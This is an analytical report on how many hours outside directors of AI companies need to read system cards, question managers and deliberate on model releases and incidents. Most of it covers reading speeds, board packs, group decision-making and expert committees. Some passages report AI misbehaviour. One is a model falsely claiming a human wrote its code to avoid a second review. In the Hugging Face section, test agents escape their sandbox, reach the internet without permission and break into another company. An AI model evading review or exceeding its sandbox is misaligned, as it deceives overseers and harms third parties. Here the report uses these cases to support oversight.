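The shares are fairly stable across the four cards:

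| System card | Summary, pages | Core, pages | Core with alignment chapter, pages | Full, pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1 | 39 (16%) | 130 (53%) | 245 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2 | 56 (18%) | 175 (55%) | 319 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 27 (19%) | 58 (40%) | 145 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 4 | 49 (23%) | 98 (47%) | 210 |
| Average | 2 | 43 (19%) | 115 (50%) | 230 |

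An average card therefore has about 56,000 words, including about 10,000 in the core, or 28,000 with the alignment chapter. Allowing 1,000 words for the summary is reasonable, since the latest of the four is also the longest. These figures are based on an even spread of words across the pages, which is only roughly right. The summary pages of the June card have over 400 words each, so a core with few charts could be several thousand words longer.

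Over the year, the 13 summaries total about 13,000 words and the 13 core readings about 120,000. These shares of the full text do not apply to Risk Reports, which are almost entirely about catastrophic risk, so reading the core means reading nearly the whole report.

### How much a returning reader can skip

Anyone who has read one card will find much of the next familiar. The two core chapters of the September card for Fable 5.1 have 44 headings, and about 36 have a close counterpart in the June card for Fable 5. The new headings mostly cover cyber safeguards and measures of how much AI speeds up research.

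Sections with matching headings may still contain new results. The section that opens the policy evaluations in the Sonnet 5 card explains how Anthropic assesses risk and summarises its findings. About 80% of the section's roughly 950 words repeat the Fable 5 card, from three weeks earlier, almost word for word. The repeated passages mainly describe the process and define the thresholds, while the rest mainly gives Anthropic's conclusions about Sonnet 5.

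It is reasonable to assume that a returning reader can skip 30% of the core, with a range of 15% to 50%. That would cut the year's core reading from about 120,000 words to just under 90,000. Eighty per cent is too high for the core as a whole because later sections are mostly new test results.

Regular reviewers of these cards skip a good deal. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on LessWrong, describes the previous three cards as "very similar documents" and glosses over what did not change much. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) also concentrates on what was new. But both reviewers had already read many cards, and a newly appointed trustee would have to start with the definitions.

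Some cards also matter less than others. Anthropic described at least six of the year's 13 models as no more capable overall than ones it had already assessed. For example, it reported that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier (*System Card* for Opus 4.8, 2026) and that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 (*System Card* for Opus 5, 2026). Anthropic also tests such models less intensively. It gave Sonnet 5 only automated tests for biological risk, without the expert sessions and trials with human participants that a more capable model might receive. The policy evaluations in the Sonnet 5 card fill 18 pages instead of 42.

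A director could reasonably read only the summaries of those six cards and the core of the other seven. The cores of the three measured Fable and Mythos cards average 48 pages, so seven would be about 80,000 words, or just under 60,000 without the repetition. The risk is that a weaker model can still be dangerous. Anthropic (2026) made that point on its Transparency Hub about Haiku 5.5, the smallest model of the year, while rating the model's alignment risk as low.

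A reader who skips familiar text can also miss important changes of a word or two. The executive summary of Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 originally rated alignment risk as "low". On June 25 the company corrected this to "very low", to match the detailed assessment. It raised the rating to "low" in its August Risk Report, after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, and the September card for Fable 5.1 repeated the new rating. Someone who read the June summary in its first 16 days and then the September one would have seen "low" both times, even though Anthropic's estimate of the risk had gone up. The September summary states the change outright, but a reader who remembered the uncorrected version might well have been confused.

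Other edits after release are mostly trivial. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026) recorded changes to 251 sentences of that card on July 14, many of them corrections to spacing, punctuation or page numbers. But two days after the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic changed how one of the model's new safeguards worked and rewrote the passages describing it. Directors need someone to tell them when an edit affects the judgement they relied on, but nobody needs to reread a card after each correction.

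### Growth in length

System cards used to be much shorter. Willison, in *System Card*, put the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 at 120 pages, nearly three times as long as the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, which implies the earlier card was just over 40 pages. The Opus 4.5 card was 150 pages in November 2025, according to dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025). The Fable 5 card, at 319 pages, was more than two and a half times as long as the Opus 4 card from 13 months earlier.

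A new card is not always longer than the last. The September card for Fable 5.1 had 210 pages, about a third fewer than its June predecessor. Most of the reduction came from the alignment assessment, which shrank from 119 pages to 49, though the chapters on benchmarks and model welfare also got shorter. The core shrank only from 56 pages to 49. It was still longer than the 39-page core of April's Mythos Preview card, even though the Mythos Preview card was 35 pages longer overall. A director who reads only the core is therefore partly protected from swings in total length.

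The number of cards may matter more than their length. At 43 core pages a card, each additional card adds about 10,000 words of core reading. Anthropic would have to lengthen the core of each of the 13 cards by about three pages to add as much.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's cards are much shorter. In *GPT 5.5*, his review of the GPT-5.5 card, Mowshowitz contrasted them with Anthropic's "giant doorstops" and called the difference "stingy". If an OpenAI card is a third as long as an average Anthropic one, it has about 19,000 words, and eight reviews a year would mean reading about 150,000 words of public documents. The one-third is an assumption, and anything from a quarter to a half would fit his description.

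The core sections probably differ less in length between the two companies than the full cards do. A company that wants a brief card can leave out the interviews about model welfare and most of the benchmarks, but not the tests for biological weapons. If half of an OpenAI card concerns catastrophic risk, its core is 9,000 or 10,000 words long, about the same as Anthropic's. So 10,000 words per release is a reasonable figure for the core reading at both companies.

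A short system card can also leave a director with more to find out. Page counts do not measure how much a reader can learn or check. According to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published by the research institute Simula, its Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) compared the transparency of that card, and how far outsiders could verify it, with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

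The yearly total excludes Google's cards because its framework doesn't say that Alphabet's outside directors must read them. For OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the public card may not be the main document. With internal reports and the extra data it can request, the committee could easily have more to read about a release than OpenAI publishes.

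## How long the reading takes

At the average adult reading speed, the 319-page June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 takes a little over five hours to read. At half that speed, which is more realistic for technical material, it takes ten to eleven hours. The core reading takes one to two hours, plus time to study the charts and write down questions. The average speed comes from many experiments, but the slower speed is an assumption, because nobody appears to have timed directors reading this kind of document.

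### The average reading speed

Marc Brysbaert, a psychologist at Ghent University, combined 190 studies of reading from 1901 to 2019, with 17,887 participants. The participants read an average of 238 words a minute, well below the commonly quoted 300 (Warren 2019, *Most comprehensive review to date*). Most adults read English non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute.

The studies differed most when they used very short passages, with rates from just over 100 to nearly 400 words a minute. Longer texts gave results closer to the average, so the average should be a fair guide to reading speed for a long document. A later experiment, reported in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate when Adults Read Short Texts*, measured 252 words a minute. Using that rate instead would shorten a full reading of the June card by less than 20 minutes.

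More importantly, directors have a harder task than the participants did. Brysbaert included only studies in which people read for fun or comprehension, and excluded those in which they had to memorise the text. A director has to remember a claim well enough to question a manager about it several days later. Many directors are also older than the participants, who were aged 17 to 60, and Brysbaert notes that reading slows with age. Therefore, 238 words a minute is closer to an upper limit than a typical speed for most directors.

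### Technical text and prior knowledge

One sentence in the June card shows why technical text takes longer to read. It gives the second of Anthropic's two reasons for concluding that the model had not met the threshold for automated AI research, and at just under 60 words it takes about 15 seconds at the average speed. Anthropic argues that the model's score on a capability index departed from the historical trend by about as much as Mythos Preview's had, which doesn't fit the pattern of compounding acceleration that the threshold is meant to catch. To judge that argument, a director has to know what the index measures, find the detailed results nearly 30 pages later, and perhaps look up the Mythos Preview card, which can easily bring the total to ten minutes.

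A director who already knows the index can skip most of this. The advantage is hard to quantify, but a 2007 experiment by Reader and Payne gives some idea of how it works. They gave people 15 minutes to study four texts about the human heart, each about 1,500 words long and written at a different level. Those who had scored higher on a test of prior knowledge spent more of their time on the harder texts, although they could judge difficulty only from the content. Prior knowledge helped them choose what to read, but the experiment doesn't show how much faster they read, so any higher reading speed for specialists such as Kolter and Christiano is also an assumption.

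Extra time may not fully make up for missing knowledge. The UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted subpostmasters for two decades because of faults in its Horizon computer system. Alice Perkins, its former chair, told the public inquiry that she was unfamiliar with the language of IT and "didn't have the same instincts" when discussing it. Pantelides, in *The state of board effectiveness in 2025*, attributes the long failure partly to the board's lack of technical literacy. A director without technical knowledge could finish the reading on time and still not notice which claims to challenge.

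### What skimming misses

A director who is short of time can skim the whole document or read part of it properly. *Text Skimming* (Duggan and Payne, 2009) compared these two approaches. The study gave 32 students two articles of just over 3,000 words each, adapted from *Scientific American*, and a little over five minutes for each, enough to read half an article at 300 words a minute. Each student skimmed one whole article and read half of the other at normal speed, then judged whether 54 statements were consistent with each article.

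Students who skimmed did better on the main ideas. Skimming made no significant difference on minor details or on conclusions that the students had to infer. Those who skimmed were also more likely to call a statement true, whether or not it was.

In a second experiment, 32 other students either skimmed the text or read half of every paragraph, and skimming had no significant advantage. Eye-tracking showed that skimmers spent more time on the first half of each paragraph and on paragraphs near the top of the page. *Skim reading by satisficing*, Duggan and Payne's further analysis of the same eye movements, found more encouragingly that readers could direct their attention to the most important information and that doing so improved their test results.

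Older experiments found less benefit from skimming. Duggan and Payne describe four by Masson, published in 1982, in which faster reading reduced accuracy by about the same amount for important and unimportant statements. In another, by Dyson and Haselgrove in 2000, people scored worse on questions about texts of about 500 words when they read them at roughly twice their normal speed. These texts were short and had little structure, so readers had few clues about which parts to skip. A system card is more like the longer articles, but it is about 24 times as long as one of them.

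The readiness to answer "true" is the most worrying of these results if it carries over to directors, because a director who has skimmed a paper might accept a claim that the paper doesn't support. The experiments can't establish whether it carries over, because they tested students' memory of popular science articles and didn't test anyone's judgement of a manager's proposal.

Someone skimming the June card for its headline conclusions would probably miss a detail on page 40 that bears on loss of control. Anthropic describes how the model tried to claim that a human had written its code, to avoid a second review. This appears in a section about automated research, as one of five examples of the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers.

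A core reading is a better way to save time. A director can use a system card's contents list to find the chapters on catastrophic risk, then read those at a normal speed. Duggan and Payne deliberately prevented this kind of selection in their study by making every section of their articles relevant, so that students couldn't use the headings to find the one section that mattered.

### How directors cope with long board packs

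Directors of large companies already receive more than they have time to read. According to *Effective board reporting* (Pantelides, 2026), the average board pack had 220 pages in 2025, 27% more than in 2019. Reading it all would in theory take seven to 20 hours, at 11 to 31 pages an hour. Directors reportedly spend about four hours on it, which at those speeds is enough to read between a fifth and just over half of the pack.

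The four-hour figure is the weakest of these. Pantelides calls it anecdotal, and its main support is a survey by Pantelides's employer, Board Intelligence. The survey, *In the boardroom size matters*, found that directors spent just under four hours on a pack, 30% more than in 2011.

Board Intelligence sells software and advice for preparing board papers, so it benefits when companies believe their board packs are too long. It produced *Effective board reporting* with the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, a professional body. *Directors Want Less Volume, More Insight* (Morrison, 2026) summarises research that Board Intelligence worked on with the Society for Corporate Governance, an American association for governance professionals. The institute had reported similar complaints in an earlier survey, *Board packs are too long and backward looking to be properly effective*.

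The best independent check comes from ASIC (2019), Australia's corporate regulator, which examined the packs of board risk committees. These committees are probably the closest counterparts to OpenAI's SSC and Anthropic's safety and risk committee. At six companies, their packs averaged 293 pages, or 211 without one company that averaged 703. Board Intelligence puts the average pack for committees of all kinds at 88 pages.

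| Source | Who took part | Length of papers | Complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pantelides, *Effective board reporting* | 1,857 directors and governance professionals, since 2018 | 220 pages on average | 54% say the pack buries its key messages; 63% are not confident that directors fully read and digest it |
| Pantelides, *The state of board effectiveness in 2025* | More than 1,000 directors, executives and governance professionals | 294 pages at companies with revenue above £500 million | 57% of directors compare finding the key messages to looking for a needle in a haystack |
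| Morrison | US governance professionals | Hundreds of pages for a director who also sits on several committees | Half of organisations have had feedback that papers are too long |
| Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland | Governance professionals | Over 250 pages at the largest organisations | 74% say packs are longer than necessary |
| ASIC | Australian companies | 293 pages for a risk committee | One chair thought that 130 pages could have explained the issues in a 900-page set |

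Morrison's figure is a share of organisations, not of directors, and a single complaint could be enough for an organisation to count. Accounts of the same research also differ on some points. Morrison reports that nearly a third of organisations had heard that their papers were too detailed, while Governance Intelligence's *Directors are drowning in board papers but governance teams are fighting back* (2026) gives 43%. Both give a figure of half for papers that are too long.

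Difficult prose does not seem to be the main cause. In *Effective board reporting*, 75% of respondents found their papers easy to read and understand, though many also thought the key messages were hard to find. The placement of information may be one reason. In ASIC's review, one risk report mostly covered the risks that were under control before those above the company's limit, and other reports left important information to the appendices. If directors skim as the students did, giving most of their attention to the beginning, they are likely to miss the worst news in such a report.

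### The June card in hours

The 319-page June card has an estimated 76,000 words, or about 238 a page, based on its actual text. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, it takes about 5.3 hours to read. The word count could be off by as much as 10%, which would add or remove about half an hour. Assuming 300 words a page instead would give about 96,000 words and a reading time of 6.7 hours.

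The slower rate is harder to choose. Pantelides' estimate implies 11 to 31 pages an hour, which at 238 words a page would be about 45 to 125 words a minute. Board packs may have more words per page than system cards, in which case the true speeds would be higher. For a director without a technical background, 120 words a minute, about half the average, seems reasonable. A specialist might read at close to 238 words a minute, and someone new to the subject at 80.

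At 120 words a minute, the full card takes 10.6 hours and the 13,000-word core takes 1.8. Adding the whole alignment chapter raises the core to 5.8 hours, which changes the total more than switching between the average and technical reading rates does. The two-page executive summary takes seven minutes.

### What the reading speed leaves out

Reading speed accounts only for the time it takes to get through the words. A chart with 20 words of labels may take several minutes to understand, as may a table of test results. Footnotes, unfamiliar terms and references to the latest Risk Report interrupt the reader. Pantelides's figure of seven to 20 hours for a board pack also excludes note-taking, fact-checking, cross-referencing and analysing charts.

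A reasonable allowance for this extra work is half the reading time. For the core of the June card, that is about 55 minutes: perhaps 25 for charts and tables, 15 for footnotes, terms and cross-references, and 15 for writing questions. The technical rate already includes time to reread difficult sentences. A director who wants to reread a whole chapter on the morning of the meeting would need more time.

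The average reading speed and the length of the June card (within its margin of error) are the only inputs to this calculation based on measurement. The technical rate and all three allowances are judgements, and together they lower the overall pace to 80 words a minute, or 4,800 an hour.

| Document | Words | Text at the average rate | Text at the technical rate | Technical rate with allowance |
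| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June card, summary | 850 | 4 minutes | 7 minutes | 11 minutes |
| June card, core | 13,000 | 55 minutes | 1.8 hours | 2.7 hours |
| June card, core with alignment chapter | 42,000 | 2.9 hours | 5.8 hours | 8.8 hours |
| June card, full | 76,000 | 5.3 hours | 10.6 hours | 15.8 hours |
| Average Anthropic card, core | 10,000 | 42 minutes | 1.4 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Average Anthropic card, full | 56,000 | 3.9 hours | 7.8 hours | 11.7 hours |
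| Risk Report (assumed length) | 35,000 | 2.5 hours | 4.9 hours | 7.3 hours |
| New version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (assumed length) | 12,000 | 50 minutes | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours |

The central estimate for reading the core of an average card is therefore about two hours. A returning reader who can skip 30% of it needs about an hour and a half. A specialist who reads 238 words a minute and adds a quarter to that time for charts and notes would finish in under an hour. A newcomer who reads 80 words a minute and spends as long again on everything else would need just over four hours.

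Four hours is also roughly how long directors reportedly spend on an entire board pack. In that time, a director reading at the technical rate could study the core of the June card properly and read the 36 pages on whether the alignment assessment is reliable, but would have little time for the charts in those pages. An SSC member may be able to spend that long on a release, since the committee deals only with safety and security. A member of Anthropic's full board who did so would have no time left for the rest of the pack.

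The deadline matters as well as the total reading time. Risk Reports take longer to read than the core of a card, but Anthropic's directors usually receive them after managers have approved them and can spread the reading over several weeks. Directors have to read the papers for a release decision before the meeting, and Pantelides found that only 48% of organisations always get papers to directors five working days ahead. Spread over five working days, the core of the June card takes just over half an hour a day to read, and the full card takes more than three hours a day.

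## How long briefing and deliberation take

Each director probably needs about two and a half hours of meeting time for a major model release: half an hour for management's presentation, an hour for questions and an hour for discussion among the directors alone. One hour may be enough for a model much like the last one, while a model with new and dangerous abilities could justify a full day. These figures are less certain than the reading times, because nobody appears to have timed a board doing this well. They are based on experiments about how groups share information and on the part-time expert committees that advise the US government on nuclear reactors and medicines.

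### Facts that only one member knows

A meeting can improve on the directors' separate opinions only if they tell each other something new. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which each member of a group gets different facts and the best choice becomes clear only when the group combines its members' facts.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reported the first of these experiments. Groups of four students chose between three imaginary candidates for student body president, using 16 facts about each. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. In some groups every member read all 48 facts, and 83% of those groups chose A. In the other groups, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones. The members of each group still had every fact between them, but only 18% of these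 groups chose A.

In one version of the experiment, the share of students who favoured B, the weaker candidate, rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards, even though Stasser and Titus had warned them that others might have different information. Seven of the 38 groups with divided information chose A, and each included at least two people who had preferred A from the start.

Stasser and Titus give two reasons for this. A fact is more likely to come up if four people know it than if only one does, because any of the four can mention it. People also tend to remember and mention facts that support the option they already prefer. In a 1989 experiment by Stasser, Taylor and Hanna, groups discussed 45% of the facts that everyone knew but only 18% of those that a single member knew.

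The main meta-analysis, by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), combined 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups whose information was divided among their members were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all knew everything. Groups also mentioned far more shared facts than unique ones, a difference of about two standard deviations, which is very large for a psychological effect. Groups that brought out more of their unique information made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The proportion of discussion devoted to unique facts was more weakly related to decision quality, with a correlation of 0.25.

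*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009), an earlier and broader meta-analysis, combined 72 studies of about 4,800 groups. Sharing facts that not all members already knew had a correlation of 0.50 with team performance, compared with 0.32 for talking openly in general. A frank and friendly board may therefore still miss a lot if its directors don't share what only some of them know.

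Two of their other results are discouraging for boards. Groups favoured facts that every member already knew more strongly on matters of judgement (0.86) than on tasks with a demonstrably correct answer (0.62), although the higher figure comes from only four studies. The decision to release a model is closer to a matter of judgement. Groups of similar people also shared somewhat more information than mixed groups (0.22), so a committee that combines a machine learning researcher, a general and a lawyer may share less even though it has more to gain from sharing.

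### Experienced board members

Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave a hidden-profile task to 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. About three-quarters sat on supervisory boards, which monitor managers much as outside directors do. Groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a management job.

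Only eight of the 42 groups that reached a decision (19%) chose the best candidate. The task was easy for anyone with all the facts, since eight other board members who saw the complete profiles had all chosen correctly. Of the 35 groups that began with a majority for one candidate, 29 stayed with that candidate. Most groups were still fairly confident in their decision, and those that finished sooner tended to be more confident.

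Abele, Stasser and Vaughan-Parsons, in *Information Sharing and Cognitive Centrality*, used a more realistic method, letting senior business executives look up information about job candidates themselves so that differences in knowledge arose naturally. The executives still mentioned more common facts than unique ones, although the reasons seemed to differ from those in laboratory studies.

### Whether a longer meeting helps

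More time is not enough by itself. Most of the Dutch groups decided in under 12 minutes, and those that took longer did no better. About half of the groups had to follow a procedure, either speaking for an assigned candidate or listing each candidate's strengths and weaknesses. These groups talked for longer and felt they had weighed the arguments better, but three of 21 chose the best candidate, compared with five of 21 without a procedure, a difference that could be due to chance. Pooled results from 20 publications show a weaker bias towards shared facts in discussions of less than half an hour than in longer ones.

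Extra time seems to help more when people have the evidence in front of them. In *Time Pressure Affects Process and Performance in Hidden-Profile Groups* (2012), groups of three chose between two imaginary cholesterol drugs. Groups under low time pressure chose the better drug more often, particularly if they could keep their papers during the discussion. Groups with papers favoured facts that only one member had, while groups working from memory favoured shared facts, as usual. Groups whose papers also marked the unshared facts did best. Coffeng and colleagues had collected the papers before the discussion and allowed no notes, which may be why extra minutes helped the Dutch board members so little.

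The evidence on structured discussion is mixed. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups shared more information when their discussions were more structured (0.41). But Coffeng and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which having people speak for an assigned option brought out more facts without improving the decisions. A chair who asks each director in turn for objections will probably hear more of them, but can't count on a better decision.

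Disagreement has mixed results too. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a summary of a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, lists it among the things that help, along with asking people before the meeting to recall what they know. But when Stasser and Titus divided their groups between candidates B and C, the groups were no more likely to discover A. None of the seven Dutch groups that began without a majority found the best candidate either.

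Nearly all the groups that succeeded in these two experiments had a member who preferred the right answer before the discussion began. This suggests that a long meeting is a poor substitute for reading. A director who finds a weak point in a risk assessment beforehand has some chance of persuading the others, but if all the directors have read only the executive summary, they probably won't discover it by talking.

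Adding members doesn't reliably help. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* describes work by Lu and colleagues in which larger groups talked for longer but spent more of the discussion on shared facts. Tausczik and Huang tested online groups of 4 to 32 people and found that medium-sized ones did best, because larger groups brought out more facts but had more trouble clearing up misunderstandings.

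Having more to read can also be a problem. In the 1985 experiment, students who had read all 48 facts remembered fewer of the winner's bad points after the discussion than before it. Stasser and Titus suggest that the students were overloaded and coped by focusing on what supported the popular choice.

### From the laboratory to the boardroom

The experiments probably exaggerate the problem in some ways. Researchers design hidden-profile tasks so that most members start out misled, whereas directors normally receive the same board pack and can keep it open during the meeting. Directors also know one another and have much more at stake than students choosing a hypothetical president.

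In other ways boards have a harder job, because each director may know something the others don't. Busy directors will not all have read the same parts of a long system card, and their expertise differs. A machine learning researcher may be the only one to notice a badly designed test, and a retired general may be the only one to notice a gap in security.

The most serious gap is between what directors know and what employees know. Directors can't learn a fact from each other if none of them knows it, so they need time to question managers and, ideally, the people who ran the tests. They also need time to talk without managers in the room. A proposal to release a model makes release the favoured option from the start, and people who have just heard a confident case for it may be slow to mention a doubt.

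These studies are useful for deciding how directors should spend a meeting, but an experiment with a 15-minute discussion can't establish how many hours directors need. Expert committees that judge technical hazards are a better guide to the number of hours.

### The reactor committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of part-time experts, advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on reactor safety. By law, the committee must review every application to build or operate a commercial reactor. The NRC's *Request for Qualified Candidates for Appointment to the Advisory Committee* (2026) requires new members to be able to commit about 100 days a year and limits their pay to 130 days a year.

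*Improving the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (Emche, Greenwald and colleagues, 2023) puts the committee's schedule at about ten full meetings and 50 subcommittee meetings a year. Members share the subcommittee work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *ACRS Subcommittee Structure* (2024) assigns each of ten members to two to four subcommittees, not counting the one on safety research and some reviews of particular designs.

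The time per review has to be estimated from these figures. At eight hours a day, 100 days is 800 hours. If each subject takes one or two of the 50 subcommittee meetings a year, the committee handles 25 to 50 subjects, and each takes 16 to 32 hours of a member's time. If members spend half of that time in meetings and the rest reading and writing, the meetings take 8 to 16 hours per subject. Apart from the 100 days and the 50 meetings, which come from a source, the inputs to this estimate are assumptions.

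A full licensing review probably takes longer than this average. Members do not sit on every subcommittee, so they spread their days over fewer subjects than the calculation assumes. A new reactor design can also have its own subcommittee, as designs by NuScale and Kairos did in 2023.

The committee's work has changed since then. In May 2025 an executive order told the committee to do only the minimum the law requires and to focus its reviews on issues that are "unique, novel and noteworthy", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. A year later the commission was still asking new members for 100 days. If the committee now holds fewer meetings, each subject may be getting more time.

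Some of that time may be unnecessary. Emche and colleagues, whose organisation wants advanced reactors in use quickly, interviewed more than 35 people, including current and former committee members. Interviewees complained about repeated reviews of familiar technology and about members who asked questions out of personal curiosity. Emche and colleagues recommend merging duplicate meetings and concentrating on new issues that matter for safety. They also recommend setting a firm deadline for papers and postponing the meeting if staff miss it. This would be a good rule for a board considering a model release.

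They accept that the committee's broad reviews made sense in its early years, when almost everything about reactors was new and the government's staff had little experience. Frontier AI today is more like those first reactors than like the standard designs the committee has seen many times. That is a reason to be cautious about cutting directors' briefings to save time.

### Medicines committees

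The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also consults part-time committees of outside experts, often on whether a new medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. A meeting on one product typically takes a working day. The manufacturer and the FDA's reviewers present evidence and take members' questions, and the public can comment. The committee then discusses the agency's questions and often votes, but the FDA makes the final decision.

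An eight-hour day might plausibly include three hours of presentations, two of questions, one for the public and two of committee discussion. If the briefing papers have 150 pages of 300 words each, a member who reads 80 words a minute, the estimated speed for directors, needs a little over nine hours to prepare. These figures are assumptions about a typical meeting, not averages from FDA records, so they deserve less weight than the reactor committee's 100 days.

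| Hours per member | Reactor committee, per subject (derived) | Medicines committee, per product (assumed) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meetings | 8–16 | 8 |
| Preparation and writing | 8–16 | 9 |
| Total | 16–32 | 17 |

### How a board's task differs

Agency employees examine the application before either kind of committee sees it, and the reactor committee also has its own support staff under an executive director, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Boards usually lack this help, and outside directors mostly rely on the managers whose work they are checking.

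The committees' questions are narrower, too. The reactor committee helps the NRC decide whether there is "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection, a legal standard the agency has applied for decades. Directors of an AI company have to judge the evidence against thresholds the company wrote itself and may have revised a few months earlier. Reactor and medicine reviews also run for months or years, so an expert can ask for another analysis and return to the subject, while directors may have only days before a model launches.

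A board only has to check the managers' judgement, whereas the reactor committee writes its own public report on each application. The other differences all suggest that directors would need more time than the experts to reach an equally sound technical judgement, but for most releases the board's much smaller task probably outweighs them. The committees' meeting hours are therefore best treated as the top of the range for a board.

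Both kinds of committee deliberate mostly in public, so they offer little guidance on how long private discussion takes. An estimate for that part of a review has to come from the hidden-profile research and simple arithmetic.

### Hours per review

The middle estimate is for a committee of five that has read the core of a system card. Because the directors already have the papers, management's presentation can be as short as half an hour. That allows seven or eight minutes for each of the core's four areas (chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and alignment), enough to explain the main conclusions and what has changed since the last model.

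Questions should get more time than the presentation because they can bring out facts that are not in the papers. Fifteen minutes per area, or an hour in total, is enough for perhaps three serious questions on each area, with answers and a follow-up.

The discussion without management might take an hour. If each of five directors raises two points that the others may have missed, and the committee spends four minutes on each point, that takes 40 minutes. The other 20 minutes are for agreeing on a decision, any conditions and how to record disagreement.

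The low estimate assumes a model no more capable than ones the directors have already reviewed, or a minor change to a safety framework. In these cases, fifteen minutes of presentation and half an hour of questions may be enough. In a 15-minute private discussion, five directors can each spend two minutes on one point, which leaves five minutes to decide. A shorter discussion would make it hard to hear from everyone.

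The high estimate is eight hours, which is the low end of the reactor committee's range and the assumed length of an FDA meeting. It is meant for a model or Risk Report that raises a new kind of danger, such as the first model to meet a threshold for automated AI research. The eight hours include two hours of presentations, so that outside experts can speak as well as managers, and three hours of questions, which allow 45 minutes for each area. The remaining three hours are for private discussion, in which each director could raise four points for six minutes each, with an hour left to reach a decision.

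| Part of the review | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Management's presentation | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| Directors' questions | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Briefing (presentation and questions) | 45 minutes | 1.5 hours | 5 hours |
| Deliberation (discussion without management) | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Total | 1 hour | 2.5 hours | 8 hours |

Every entry is an assumption, and the hour of private discussion is probably the easiest to dispute, because a chair might reasonably say that five people who agree don't need it. But quick agreement is weak evidence that the directors have considered everything. In the experiments, groups that agreed early were often wrong, and the Dutch board members who decided fastest were also more satisfied with how they had decided.

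These hours can be spread over more than one meeting. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee often asked for more data before a final review, which suggests that its members sometimes need a second meeting. Splitting the middle estimate into 90 minutes of briefing and, a day or two later, an hour of deliberation would give staff time to answer difficult questions and directors time to reread the papers, but everyone would have to be free twice before the launch.

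Anthropic's safety and risk committee has only two members, so with the same allowance of two points each, its private discussion would take about 35 minutes instead of an hour. Its questions would still take about an hour, because two people have to cover the same four areas as five.

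## What incidents and disputed releases demand

Incidents and disputed releases probably add about 25 hours to a director's year, though a quiet year might add only 4 and a very bad one about 85. This is the roughest of the estimates because it rests on a handful of cases, nearly all from 2026, and no company appears to have published how long its directors spent on any of them. The public documents give dates and lengths, and OpenAI has disclosed a little about what managers told its Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

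### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. Working as AI agents, the models got out of their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) gave most of these dates in a technical report that August:

| Date (2026) | Event |
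| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to similar activity, and on-call staff advise that the test can go on |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected software service offline; cyber tests resume two days later |
| July 8–13 | Agents get back online and break into Hugging Face |
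| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| July 19–21 | OpenAI notices unusual activity, links it to Hugging Face and discloses its part |
| August 26 | OpenAI and two outside research organisations publish reports |

OpenAI (2026) stated in a public disclosure first posted on July 21 that the SSC was overseeing the review. Managers were also regularly briefing the committee on new security controls, which slowed the company's research, and on what those controls cost. On July 28 OpenAI promised to discuss the results with the SSC and the internal Safety Advisory Group once the review was complete. There seems to be no public account of how often the committee met, what it asked for, or whether that discussion took place.

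The committee would have had good reason to ask about a decision made on June 27. That day, staff traced the suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using a message board, and decided they did not need to stop the test. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later. The June 27 decision appears on page 8 of the technical report but not in the 16-event timeline in OpenAI's shorter public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The summary says that a team saw warning signs in May and that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. A director who read only the summary would have known that OpenAI missed warnings, but not that staff had considered stopping a test and let it continue.

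The technical report also leaves out much of what directors most need to judge. OpenAI limited it to technical lessons and was still separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave during training and testing. That review is closer to a director's job because it concerns who raises the alarm and who can stop a run.

Directors can't take part in the first response. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive the most serious alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A part-time committee can review that rule in advance and check afterwards whether staff followed it.

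### METR's part in the investigation

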